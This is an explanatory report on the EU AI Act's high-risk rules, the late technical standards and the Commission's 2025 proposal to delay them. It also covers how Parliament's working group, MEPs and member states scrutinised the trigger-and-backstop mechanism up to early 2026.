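# The European Parliament's AI Act working group and the proposal to delay the high-risk rules

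## The high-risk rules, the working group and the calls for a pause, up to autumn 2025

The *Artificial Intelligence Act*, adopted by the European Parliament and Council in 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of AI, sets heavy requirements for a wider group of "high-risk" systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to postpone them, which required the agreement of Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. Parliament's working group on the Act had been running for a year when the Commission made its proposal. Members of Parliament (MEPs) questioned the plan there and in two full committees before Parliament and Council adopted an amended version in June 2026.

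### What makes a system high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system can count as high-risk in two ways. One depends on what people use it for. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Within each area the annex names particular uses, such as filtering job applications, scoring a person's creditworthiness or helping an authority examine an asylum claim. Systems with any of the listed uses are called Annex III systems.

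Annex I of the AI Act lists twenty EU product laws, including those on lifts, toys, machinery, medical devices and cars. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. A provider, meaning the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The provider must then document that conclusion and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

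The provider of any system that remains high-risk must manage its risks over the system's whole life, train it on relevant and representative data, and check those data for bias. The system must log events automatically, and a person must be able to oversee it, override its output and stop it. The provider must give customers instructions that state how accurate the system is and where it may fail. It must also have a quality management system and keep technical documentation for ten years. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the requirements, and then apply the CE mark, which is also used on other goods.

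The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the final wording of the relevant clause, under which the bans apply from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The general start date, which covers Annex III systems, is 2 August 2026. Annex I systems had until 2 August 2027. The Commission had 18 months from entry into force, until early February 2026, to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. On that schedule, a provider unsure whether its system was high-risk would have had about six months between the guidelines and the August 2026 start date.

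### The missing standards

The duties are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not give a figure or a test method. Harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical standards requested by the Commission, supply this detail. If a firm follows one, authorities must start by assuming that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only once the Commission has assessed the finished standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

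Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. Their members are the national standards organisations, and a joint committee, JTC 21, does the work on AI with experts from more than 20 countries. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act was published. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, gives the original deadline as 30 April 2025.

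The standards were already running late in August 2024, the month the Act entered into force. *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (Brandstätter, 2024) reported that the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, expected to finish only at the end of 2025. By April 2025 the estimate had moved into 2026. The Commission then adopted a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the Annex III rules were to start. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation to national officials in September 2025, put the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The standards body behind the presentation blamed the subject's novelty and technical difficulty, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard before.

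In mid-October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final formal vote. Comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version of the standard. The target was the fourth quarter of 2026, so even the accelerated plan missed 2 August. Some of the committee's own experts had misgivings about the shortcut, as the ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) recorded. The newsletter, for which the European Trade Union Confederation acts as secretariat, also shows how uneven progress was:

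| Subject of the standard | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public consultation until 22 January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Draft with the Commission for a preview before consultation |
| Risk management | Experts still working through objections to the text |
| Logging | International draft about to go to a three-month ballot |
| Datasets, and bias | Working drafts expected, tentatively, in December |
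| Accuracy and robustness | New scope approved, drafting under way |

The delay in the standards mattered less in law than the debate sometimes suggested, at least for most Annex III systems. In April 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed out that standards "are not mandatory" and that firms could build high-risk systems without them, though with much more effort (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider assesses its own system, with or without standards. Without them, it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and defend the answer if an authority asks.

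The lack of standards had more serious consequences for other systems. A provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself only if it applies harmonised standards or an official substitute. If neither exists, it must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. Some product laws likewise let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it applies all the relevant standards. Under the AI Act, it keeps that option only if it also applies standards for the AI requirements.

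If the standards miss their deadline and none is expected to be published within a reasonable period, the Commission may instead write "common specifications" under Article 41, which carry the same presumption of conformity. Regnier hinted at "temporary alternative solutions" in April. But CEN and CENELEC were promising to deliver the standards in 2026, so one could argue that the second condition was not met.

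### The working group

Parliament usually has little to do with a law once it has passed. MEPs who work on technology had been trying to change that, and in 2022–2024 they set up groups to follow the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. In July 2024 Parliament decided to do the same for the AI Act, partly to keep political pressure on the Commission, according to Bertuzzi (2024) in *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law's implementation*. CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation* also mentions specific worries about how openly the Commission was staffing its new AI Office, which implements the Act and supervises general-purpose models, and about what part civil society would have in the process.

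The group belongs jointly to two committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which had shared the work on the Act. It first met in Strasbourg on 24 October 2024. Each committee supplied a co-chair, and Kroet (2024) described their different backgrounds in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*. Brando Benifei, an Italian in the centre-left S&D group, chairs for IMCO and had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, chairs for LIBE. He had entered the European Parliament in July 2024, after a career in the Irish parliament, and later became a rapporteur, or lead MEP, on the bill to delay the high-risk rules.

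The group monitors and scrutinises how the Commission and the member states carry out the Act, in practice by inviting people and questioning them. *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group* (Kroet) lists Commission officials and industry representatives as the usual guests of such groups. Other public bodies also attend. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI, spoke to the members about enforcement, and the text is available as *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026). The group cannot legislate, so it does not table amendments or vote on bills. Parliament sent the proposal to delay the rules to the full IMCO and LIBE committees.

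Most of the group's meetings take place behind closed doors. The co-chairs then report to their committees in public session, and these reports are the main public record of the meetings. McNamara gave the first to LIBE on 21 November 2024. Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* reports that Benifei spoke to IMCO three weeks later about the draft code of practice for general-purpose models and wanted some of its measures to be clearer and stronger. The European Parliament's page for the group links to recordings of reports from almost every month of early 2025, and of others on 24 September and 3 December. Many of the same MEPs sit in the group and in the committees, so it is easy to attribute to the group what an MEP said in a committee hearing. For example, the best-known exchange of 2025 on a pause took place in LIBE.

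### The calls for a pause

That exchange came at the end of a summer of lobbying. On 3 July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 large European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", Brussels shorthand for postponing the date from which rules apply. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* describes the request as covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models were due to apply the following month. Regnier turned the request down the next day, telling reporters that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

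On 9 July, 43 civil society associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, wrote to three commissioners urging them not to delay or reopen the Act. According to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, they singled out the growing pressure for a stop-the-clock mechanism. They feared that "simplification", the Commission's word for its programme to cut red tape, would become a cover for deregulation, and they saw no credible evidence that the Act needed simplifying.

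The most prominent call for a pause came on 16 September from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, whose 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, said that the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and that codes of practice and guidelines had made responsibilities clearer. He wanted to hold back only the next stage, the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks", though news reports presented his speech as a call to pause the AI Act.

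Draghi wanted to wait because he doubted the rules themselves, which he thought should rely more on judging AI after it is in use. He did not mention the late standards. A delay on his grounds has no obvious end, because nobody can say when the drawbacks are well enough understood, whereas a delay for the standards could end once they are ready. The two arguments therefore justify different lengths of delay, although both supported postponement in autumn 2025 and people who held one could easily support the other.

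Six days later, on 22 September, Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, appeared before LIBE. "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act," he told the committee, adding that it was "not on the table". Kroet, in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, took this to mean that the Commission was not considering a stop-the-clock at all. A fuller account by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, supports a narrower reading. Asked whether he was also excluding a partial stop-the-clock for some of the rules, Volman replied only that the Commission wanted to help companies and make the rules work in practice. Politico reported at the time that the Commission was considering a pause of six or twelve months for the high-risk rules.

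A general moratorium would have suspended the whole Act, including the bans and the general-purpose rules that already applied. The Commission never proposed one. Two months after Volman spoke to LIBE in September, it proposed postponing the high-risk dates and making some smaller changes. Volman's statement was compatible with that proposal, but Regnier's in July was not. Between the two statements, the Commission had stopped denying that any part of the timetable might move, although an MEP listening in September could easily have missed the change.

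Several MEPs at the hearing were sceptical for a different reason. They did not see how the Commission could simplify a law that had barely begun to apply. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, complained more broadly that the Commission kept proposing laws, often without an impact assessment, and then had to fix them. Volman answered that the Commission had learned from this and would propose fewer new laws.

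The Commission collected views on its digital simplification package from 16 September to 14 October. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), another briefing from Parliament's research service, summarises the replies. Several business representatives wanted a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. Small and medium-sized firms, which politicians often cite when arguing for simplification, asked for guidance and support tools more than for changes to the law. On 23 October the heads of state and government called for ambitious simplification packages, including for digital rules. Shortly before the proposal came out, civil society groups and trade unions wrote again, this time to demand an immediate halt to any reopening of the Act. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November, the second day of a four-day meeting of the standards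 committee in Copenhagen.

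## How the Commission proposed and defended the delay, November and December 2025

The Commission's proposal, COM(2025) 836, postponed the high-risk rules but kept their requirements largely as they were, although Draghi had doubted the rules themselves. In recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the Commission said that standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities were all late. It argued that these delays would raise the cost of compliance so much that the August 2026 start date was no longer justified.

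Member states were partly responsible for the problem with national authorities. Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, which represents testing and certification firms, told Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that many states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name these authorities. Until they do, nobody can approve the outside assessors that some systems need.

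The Commission carried out no impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". At least for the delay, this is hard to accept, because new fixed dates were an obvious alternative. Within a month, the Commission was explaining to national governments why it had not proposed them. It did estimate savings of €297 million to €433 million, but only for the proposal as a whole. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the same systems would face the same requirements. This leaves out timing, because someone rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 would have had the Act's protection under the old timetable but might not have it under the new one.

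The Commission defended the plan in Parliament and, in much more detail, in the Council. Its officials met the Antici Group on Simplification, the national officials who handle the omnibus bills for the Council, three times before Christmas. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) contains the slides from 21 November, and two more papers with the same main title contain those from 1 and 15 December. The Council marked all three papers for limited circulation.

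### How the trigger would have worked

The Commission proposed adding a point (d) to Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates. The point covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk, set requirements for them, and list the duties of the firms that provide them and the organisations that use them.

These sections would start to apply after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Annex III systems would then have six months and Annex I systems twelve. If the Commission took no decision, or took it so late that these periods ran past the backstop dates, Annex III systems would have to comply from 2 December 2027 and Annex I systems eight months later, from 2 August 2028. So if D is the date of the decision:

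- Annex III rules start on D + 6 months or 2 December 2027, whichever is earlier.
- Annex I rules start on D + 12 months or 2 August 2028, whichever is earlier.

The Commission could, for example, decide on 2 November 2026 that its own guidelines are enough, before all the standards are finished. It could instead wait for the standards and decide on 2 February 2027, if CEN-CENELEC delivers them by the end of 2026 as promised. If the standards are late again, it might decide on 2 July 2027.

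| Commission decision | Annex III rules start | Annex I rules start | Delay against the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | 2 May 2027 | 2 November 2027 | 9 months; 3 months |
| 2 February 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 February 2028 | 12 months; 6 months |
| 2 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 July 2028 | 16 months; 11 months |
| None | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) | 16 months; 12 months |

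Six months from the July decision would end on 2 January 2028, after the backstop date for Annex III systems, so the backstop would apply instead. The Commission called 2 June 2027 "an important milestone" and told national officials that a decision after that date would no longer make sense. That is right for Annex III systems, but a decision between then and 2 August 2027 could still have brought the rules for Annex I systems forward by up to two months.

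A Commission decision could therefore only shorten the delay. If the Commission did nothing, the delay would last the full 16 or 12 months, and the text neither required a decision nor set a deadline for one. The Commission explained in recital 22 why Annex I systems should have more time than Annex III systems, as they did in the original Act, but not why it chose these backstop dates.

On 15 December the Commission explained that the postponement would also affect articles that were not themselves postponed. Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed sections. Until it applies, no system legally counts as high-risk, so other articles that refer to such systems could come into force on the old date but have no practical effect. One example is Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with the help of an Annex III system.

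Some systems sold during the delay would not have to comply even after it ended. The Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules started, unless their design later changed significantly. The Commission proposed to tie this exemption to the new start dates, and it clarified in recital 21 that lawfully selling one unit in time would exempt all later units of the same type and model. Under the backstop, a firm could sell the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling the same tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities would still have to comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline the Commission did not change.

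The proposal also contained a shorter delay for generative AI. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would have until 2 February 2027 to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Providers who conclude that their Annex III system poses no significant risk would no longer have to register it, but would still have to document that conclusion.

The changes could not take effect until Parliament and the Council agreed to them. If they did not agree by 2 August 2026, the original rules would start to apply, possibly for only a few weeks or months before new dates replaced them. According to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 8 December 2025* (2025), Politico reported that advisers and industry figures were warning of "regulatory chaos". The Commission wanted the amendments to enter into force three days after publication to avoid such a gap.

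### What Parliament heard in December

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the digital package to the full Parliament on 25 November. IMCO took it up on 3 December, at its first scheduled meeting after the proposal. The committee heard about the AI Act twice that day, from Brando Benifei on behalf of the working group and from the Commission.

Benifei reported on the working group's recent meetings with the AI Office. According to the Advertising Information Group's summary, the AI Office had described three problems: high-risk systems lacked harmonised standards, the AI Act overlapped with the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law) and the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms), and national authorities did not have enough resources. The AI Office had added that the omnibus would address these problems with targeted changes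 and leave the Act's core framework alone. This is a trade group's summary of an MEP's summary of a closed meeting, so it is better evidence of the topics than of anyone's exact words.

Of these problems, the trigger directly addressed only the standards. A delay would give national authorities more time to hire, but the Commission did not make their readiness a condition for starting the rules. It could have declared the support measures adequate while some countries still had no authority. The Commission promised guidelines on overlapping laws, including joint ones with the EU's data protection authorities. It also proposed moving the supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office, which would reduce the national authorities' work whether or not the rules were delayed. The Commission estimated that the Office would need 53 full-time staff for work that would take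 117 across the member states.

The public record does not show when the working group's meetings took place, so it is unclear whether the AI Office discussed the delay with MEPs before the Commission proposed it. The European Parliament's *Order of Business* (2025) scheduled a report by Benifei on the group for IMCO's meeting on 10 November, nine days before the proposal. However, the Parliament's page for the group lists no recording of a report between 24 September and 3 December. If Benifei spoke on 10 November, the "recent meetings" mentioned in the December report probably took place in the three weeks before that report. If IMCO dropped the item, the meetings could date back to early autumn.

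The AI Office's remarks about the omnibus suggest that at least one of the meetings took place after 19 November, or just before it, when officials already knew what the proposal would contain. The earliest dated session on the omnibus on Parliament's page was held on 4 February 2026 with the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli.

The Commission presented the package to the full IMCO committee on 3 December. Renate Nikolay, deputy director-general of the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, appeared there while Virkkunen discussed the package with the Industry committee, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. The subjects included the AI Act, data protection and cookie banners. The Commission described the package as a targeted simplification that would not weaken privacy or fundamental rights, and the political groups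 disagreed about whether that was true.

According to the Advertising Information Group's newsletter, the Commission told MEPs that it wanted the delay in order to align the Act's deadlines with the available standards. Two days earlier, on 1 December, it had given the member states a broader description, saying that the decision could rest on standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The newsletter may have shortened what Nikolay said, but the difference matters because the Commission can write guidelines by itself and much faster than CEN and CENELEC can finish standards.

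The working group met again on 8 December, this time with members of national parliaments, EU institutions and international partners. *Subject files*, IMCO's page on its current work, lists the implementation of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan and new problems of governance among the topics. The participants also discussed coordinated enforcement and democratic safeguards. The meeting was closed to the public, and the committee's short summary does not mention the omnibus. The proposal was less than three weeks old, so someone may well have raised it, but there is no public evidence of what anyone said about the delay.

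### The case put to the member states

The Commission gave its fullest defence on 15 December, in written answers to questions from member states in the Council, which had to agree to the proposal along with Parliament. The cover page of the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) lists fourteen governments that had sent comments after the meeting of 1 December, including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, but not France or Poland.

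In the first of its answers of 15 December, the Commission explained why it wanted a trigger instead of simply moving the dates. It argued that the existing timetable had failed because it did not match the time needed for implementation, and that a mechanism tied to the support tools would avoid repeating the mistake. This is reasonable, given that the expected completion of the standards had moved from April 2025 to the end of 2026. With fixed dates, lawmakers have to guess when the standards will be ready, and if they choose too late a date, the public waits longer than necessary for protection.

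The trigger corrected only that error, though. The Annex III rules would apply in December 2027 even if the standards were still unfinished, just as they would have in August 2026 under the original Act. On 1 December, the Commission confirmed that the December 2027 end date did not depend on standards, common specifications or guidelines being fully available.

Because of the trigger, a provider making plans in early 2026 could not have known whether the Annex III rules would start in May 2027, in December 2027 or at some point in between, and would have had only six months' notice of an earlier start. The Commission promised to report regularly on the progress of standards and guidelines. But its statement that predictability "is ensured" referred to the two end dates, which worked like ordinary fixed deadlines. Parliament and the Council later kept fixed dates and dropped the trigger.

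Some governments asked why the Commission would act by a simple decision. EU laws more often empower it to adopt delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, or implementing acts, on which a committee of national representatives usually votes. The Commission replied that neither was appropriate because the decision would only confirm that enough support was available, and the start dates would follow from the law itself. The decision would not amend or supplement the AI Act, as a delegated act does, or set uniform conditions for carrying it out, as an implementing act does. On 1 December the Commission had also called a decision the "procedurally fastest" choice.

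The legal argument is coherent, but it understates the Commission's discretion. The Commission insisted that it would receive no mandate to set the start date, but by choosing when to adopt the decision, it could have brought the Annex III rules forward by many months or left them at the backstop. It would have judged whether support was "adequate", and neither Parliament nor the member states would have had a formal vote on that judgement.

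The Commission's discretion under this trigger depends on what "adequate" means. The Commission answered that its two requests to the standards bodies, from 2023 and 2025, covered every subject on which it thought firms needed support. It did not say how many of the standards had to be finished, or how good a substitute had to be. On 1 December it explained that it had left this open on purpose, so that it could use the trigger even if individual standards were at different stages.

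Such flexibility had a practical case, because if the decision had to wait for the complete set of standards, the slowest one would delay all the high-risk rules. The Commission therefore planned to write transitional guidelines on the subjects with the longest delays while work on the standards continued. However, nobody outside the Commission could have predicted which mix of finished standards and guidelines it would accept.

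### Voluntary standards and "no plan B"

The member states also asked what would happen if the standards were still missing on 2 December 2027, or arrived less than six months before. The Commission replied that it would publish guidelines "well ahead" of that date for use until the standards were ready. It added that harmonised standards are voluntary, so providers can comply without them.

The second answer is correct, as Regnier had already said in April. But if providers can comply without standards in December 2027, they could in principle also do so in August 2026. The voluntary nature of standards therefore cannot by itself explain why the Commission found only the later date acceptable.

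Cost could explain it. In recital 22 the Commission claimed only that compliance without support would be much more expensive, not that it was impossible. By December 2027 firms would have had 16 more months to prepare and, if the Commission kept its promise, guidelines to work from. The defence of the backstop therefore depends heavily on the guidelines. But if guidelines can make the rules workable without standards, the Commission might have needed a much shorter delay, just long enough to write them and let firms adapt. The answers of 15 December leave open whether a shorter delay would have been enough. The Commission gave the member states no publication date for the guidelines more precise than "well ahead of 2 December 2027".

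Guidelines also offer weaker support than standards because they carry no presumption of conformity. This may be tolerable for most Annex III systems. But providers of biometric systems, and manufacturers hoping to avoid the outside assessment under product law, would still need a notified body if they had only guidelines.

The Commission proposed a partial remedy for a shortage of notified bodies. Bodies already approved under twelve of the product laws in Annex I could also assess compliance with the AI requirements, once the authority responsible for them had checked some additional conditions. They would have 18 months to apply for approval under the AI Act. The change would help manufacturers of lifts or toys, but not providers of stand-alone biometric systems.

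On 20 November, the day after the proposal, an EU official said that there was "no plan B" to technical standards for complying with the high-risk requirements, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *There's no plan B over AI Act’s standards, EU Commission official says*. Less than four weeks later, the Commission offered the member states guidelines in case the standards were late, which looks very much like a plan B. Common specifications under Article 41 would be another.

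The two positions are easier to reconcile if the official meant that nothing could replace standards permanently. The Commission described its guidelines as transitional and expected work on the standards to continue after it published the guidelines. The official was also denying that the proposed delay had slowed the standards work, and so had good reason to stress that the standards were still needed. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the standards committee met in Copenhagen that week and that the Commission pressed it there to deliver the overdue texts.

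The worry about momentum was fair, and the trigger may have made it worse. The original Act set a fixed start date for the high-risk rules, however slowly the standards progressed. Under the Commission's proposal, finishing the standards early could bring the rules forward, so a firm that wanted more time had a reason to hope that the drafting would drag on until June 2027. There is no evidence that anyone on the committee acted on this, but the Commission's answers to the member states did not address the incentive, which a fixed date would not have created.

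## What MEPs objected to, November 2025 to February 2026

The delay was one part of a larger dispute in Parliament. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published two omnibus bills, one on the AI Act and the other on the GDPR and other data and cybersecurity laws, and MEPs usually debated them together. Several of the angriest speeches were about personal data and did not mention the high-risk rules. At least one MEP who criticised the package openly accepted a later start date for those rules.

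The political groups reacted within a day or so. According to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*, S&D, the Greens/EFA and the Left already planned to reject the proposals, while the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, hoped for quick adoption. Renew had "major concerns" but liked some of the measures for businesses. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen normally relies on her own EPP, S&D and Renew for a majority. With those groups divided, Agence Europe thought the EPP might pass the bills with the far right, as it had just done with a law on corporate due diligence.

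### Reopening a law that MEPs had just agreed

The full Parliament debated the package for about an hour on 25 November. The debate appears as "Digital Package" in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2025). The Advertising Information Group summarised the speeches by political group, without naming the speakers. S&D members warned that reopening recent laws without an impact assessment could weaken data protection, and feared it would signal a move towards deregulation under US pressure.

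Sergey Lagodinsky, speaking for the Greens/EFA, also objected that the package reopened laws, some of which he had worked on, "without impact assessment, without evidence and without the clarity the companies need". His speech is in a collection of plenary speeches kept by Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party. Martin Schirdewan of the Left accused the Commission of sacrificing data protection to corporate competitiveness and worried about companies training AI on their workers' private data, but did not mention the delay.

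Some MEPs suspected American influence before the Commission made its proposal. Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan* reported that Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the Left, was preparing a written question on the part US technology lobbies had played in drafting the omnibus. About thirty MEPs from the Left, the Greens/EFA and S&D were to co-sign it. On the day of the proposal, the Green MEP Alexandra Geese warned against "a back door for deregulation benefiting Big Tech" in a press release reproduced in Geese (2025).

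Some supporters of simpler rules were suspicious too. Irena Joveva, a Slovenian vice-president of Renew, told the plenary that she supported removing duplication from EU law but that this package was a gift to the American technology giants. Her reason, according to the summary from the Office of Irena Joveva (2025), was that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said Washington would lower its steel and aluminium tariffs only if the EU softened its laws for American companies. Joveva, who like Schirdewan was talking about data, wanted the Commission to reply that Europeans' privacy and fundamental rights were not for trade.

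Virkkunen defended the proposals in the plenary by saying that the Commission had consulted European businesses and civil society widely and was "doing this package for Europe". She said that the Commission was not backing down from the AI Act's rules. In IMCO on 3 December, when S&D raised concerns about data safeguards and about how the Act classifies risk, the Commission answered that the reforms were based on EU assessments. According to the Advertising Information Group's summary, it also said that the GDPR would remain unchanged. That cannot be literally true, because Virkkunen had announced "targeted amendments to the GDPR" eight days earlier. The Commission probably meant that the level of protection would stay the same.

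The dispute became more pointed on 26 January 2026, when officials from two Commission departments appeared before the full LIBE committee. Ermert reports in *Digital "Omnibus"* that Michael McNamara, by then one of the two rapporteurs on the AI bill, found it astonishing that the drafts reproduced proposals from large technology companies "article by article". According to Andrews in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, he also asked how far these companies' demands explained some governments' wish for a delay. Those governments usually said they lacked the resources to enforce the Act. McNamara also worried about the precedent, and asked whether EU laws would now stand only until a powerful lobby or a foreign government objected to them.

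Renate Nikolay of DG Connect replied that the Commission had spent months consulting and had listened to European companies. She also cited Draghi's report on competitiveness. This did not satisfy Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Social Democrat, who wanted to see a record of the Commission's reasoning for revising laws not yet fully in force. He said the Commission could use such a record to rebut the charge that it had given in to outside pressure.

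That charge is difficult to prove for the delay itself. The American companies did want the delay. Armangau reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed it. But ASML and Mistral were among the European companies that had asked for a longer delay in July, and the French and German governments also supported the postponement. A close match between a lobbyist's draft and a new legal definition would be fairly good evidence of influence, but a match on the change of date is much weaker evidence because so many European companies and governments also wanted it.

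The complaint about the missing impact assessment has a firmer basis, because the Commission admitted that it had not done one. The omission also mattered politically. EPRS (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, identifies a risk that simplification would upset the "fragile equilibrium" reached in the original trilogues, the negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission on the final text of a law. Each side in those talks accepts some provisions in return for others, so a group that had made a concession to get a safeguard would lose out if the Commission removed the safeguard but kept the concession.

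Parliament obtained some analysis of its own, but late. According to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*, a study for IMCO published on 24 February concluded that the Commission's changes tended to weaken EU standards on data protection and AI supervision. The study gives critics of deregulation some support, but it assessed the package as a whole, so it does not settle whether 16 months was a reasonable delay for hiring or credit systems.

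### Who would decide when the rules start

Few MEPs spoke publicly about the Commission decision that could start the high-risk rules before the backstop dates, but Lagodinsky did in his plenary speech. He called stopping the clock for high-risk systems "understandable", but said that "ending it at any moment makes planning impossible". He was concerned that companies would not know their deadline until a few months before it.

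Virkkunen had opened the debate by saying that standards, specifications and guidelines should be "in place before high-risk rules apply". The backstop dates did not guarantee this. In her closing speech, which Partei des Fortschritts also reproduces, she spoke about competitiveness and simplification in general and did not answer Lagodinsky's point.

According to Andrews, Nikolay defended the delay to López Aguilar in more general terms at the LIBE hearing in January. She said companies still lacked the standards they needed, so the EU could either "simply run into this without legal certainty" or deal with the problem beforehand. Nikolay had helped negotiate the GDPR, and she thought its history showed what happens when countries apply a law differently.

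This is a good argument for some delay, but not for letting the Commission choose the start date. A fixed later date would have given companies at least as much certainty and let them plan, as Lagodinsky wanted.

Governments had already voiced doubts like Lagodinsky's by 3 December. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties* that member states had complained that the Commission's approach lacked clear criteria and predictability and gave national authorities too small a role. Even some governments that wanted a pause were uneasy. France and Germany had been among the most prominent supporters of a pause, and their digital ministers had both backed one at a summit in Berlin the day before the proposal (Euronews, 2025).

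Denmark, which chaired the Council's meetings until the end of the year, then asked governments to choose. Its discussion paper of 10 December, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), offered them these options for the start of the high-risk rules:

- the trigger as the Commission had proposed it;
- the trigger, with a stronger role for member states or the AI Board, where national representatives sit, in judging whether the support was adequate;
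- a timetable that did not depend on the support at all;
- some other solution.

The paper also asked whether the Act needed a delay, whether the proposed dates were too late or too early, and whether Annex I and Annex III systems should have different dates. An impact assessment would normally have compared options like these before the Commission made its proposal. But the Council was comparing them three weeks afterwards, when Parliament had not yet appointed the MEPs who would lead its work on the bill.

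### The August deadline

The delay would be of little use if Parliament and the Council agreed to it only after 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start. Member states asked the Commission about this risk in early December, and Denmark's paper gave it as the reason to move "as fast as possible".

Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 10 December, in *EU AI Act delays could be separated out*, that the Commission was considering a separate bill containing only the delay, in case the wider amendments stalled. Officially, the Commission remained committed to the bill it had already proposed.

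Parliament appointed its rapporteurs in January: McNamara for LIBE, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, for IMCO. By then, nearly two of the eight and a half months between the proposal and the deadline had passed. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Act Omnibus* on 16 January that the Commission had hoped for a quick review, but that McNamara did not intend to act hastily. McNamara accepted that speed mattered because of the August deadline, but added that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability" (quoted in Duball, *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*).

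Governments hoped to settle their own position by April. If they did, Parliament and the Council would have three to four months to negotiate, hold their final votes and publish the law.

At the LIBE hearing, Axel Voss, a German EPP member, said it was unclear whether the drafts would bring legal certainty and urged MEPs not to rush because of the AI Act's timetable, Ermert reported. The Commission's fallback would have eased that pressure by letting Parliament pass the new dates separately and examine everything else at a normal pace.

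Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat and a rapporteur on the data bill, objected to a change that would let developers process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems. She asked why processing by AI should need fewer safeguards than processing by other means.

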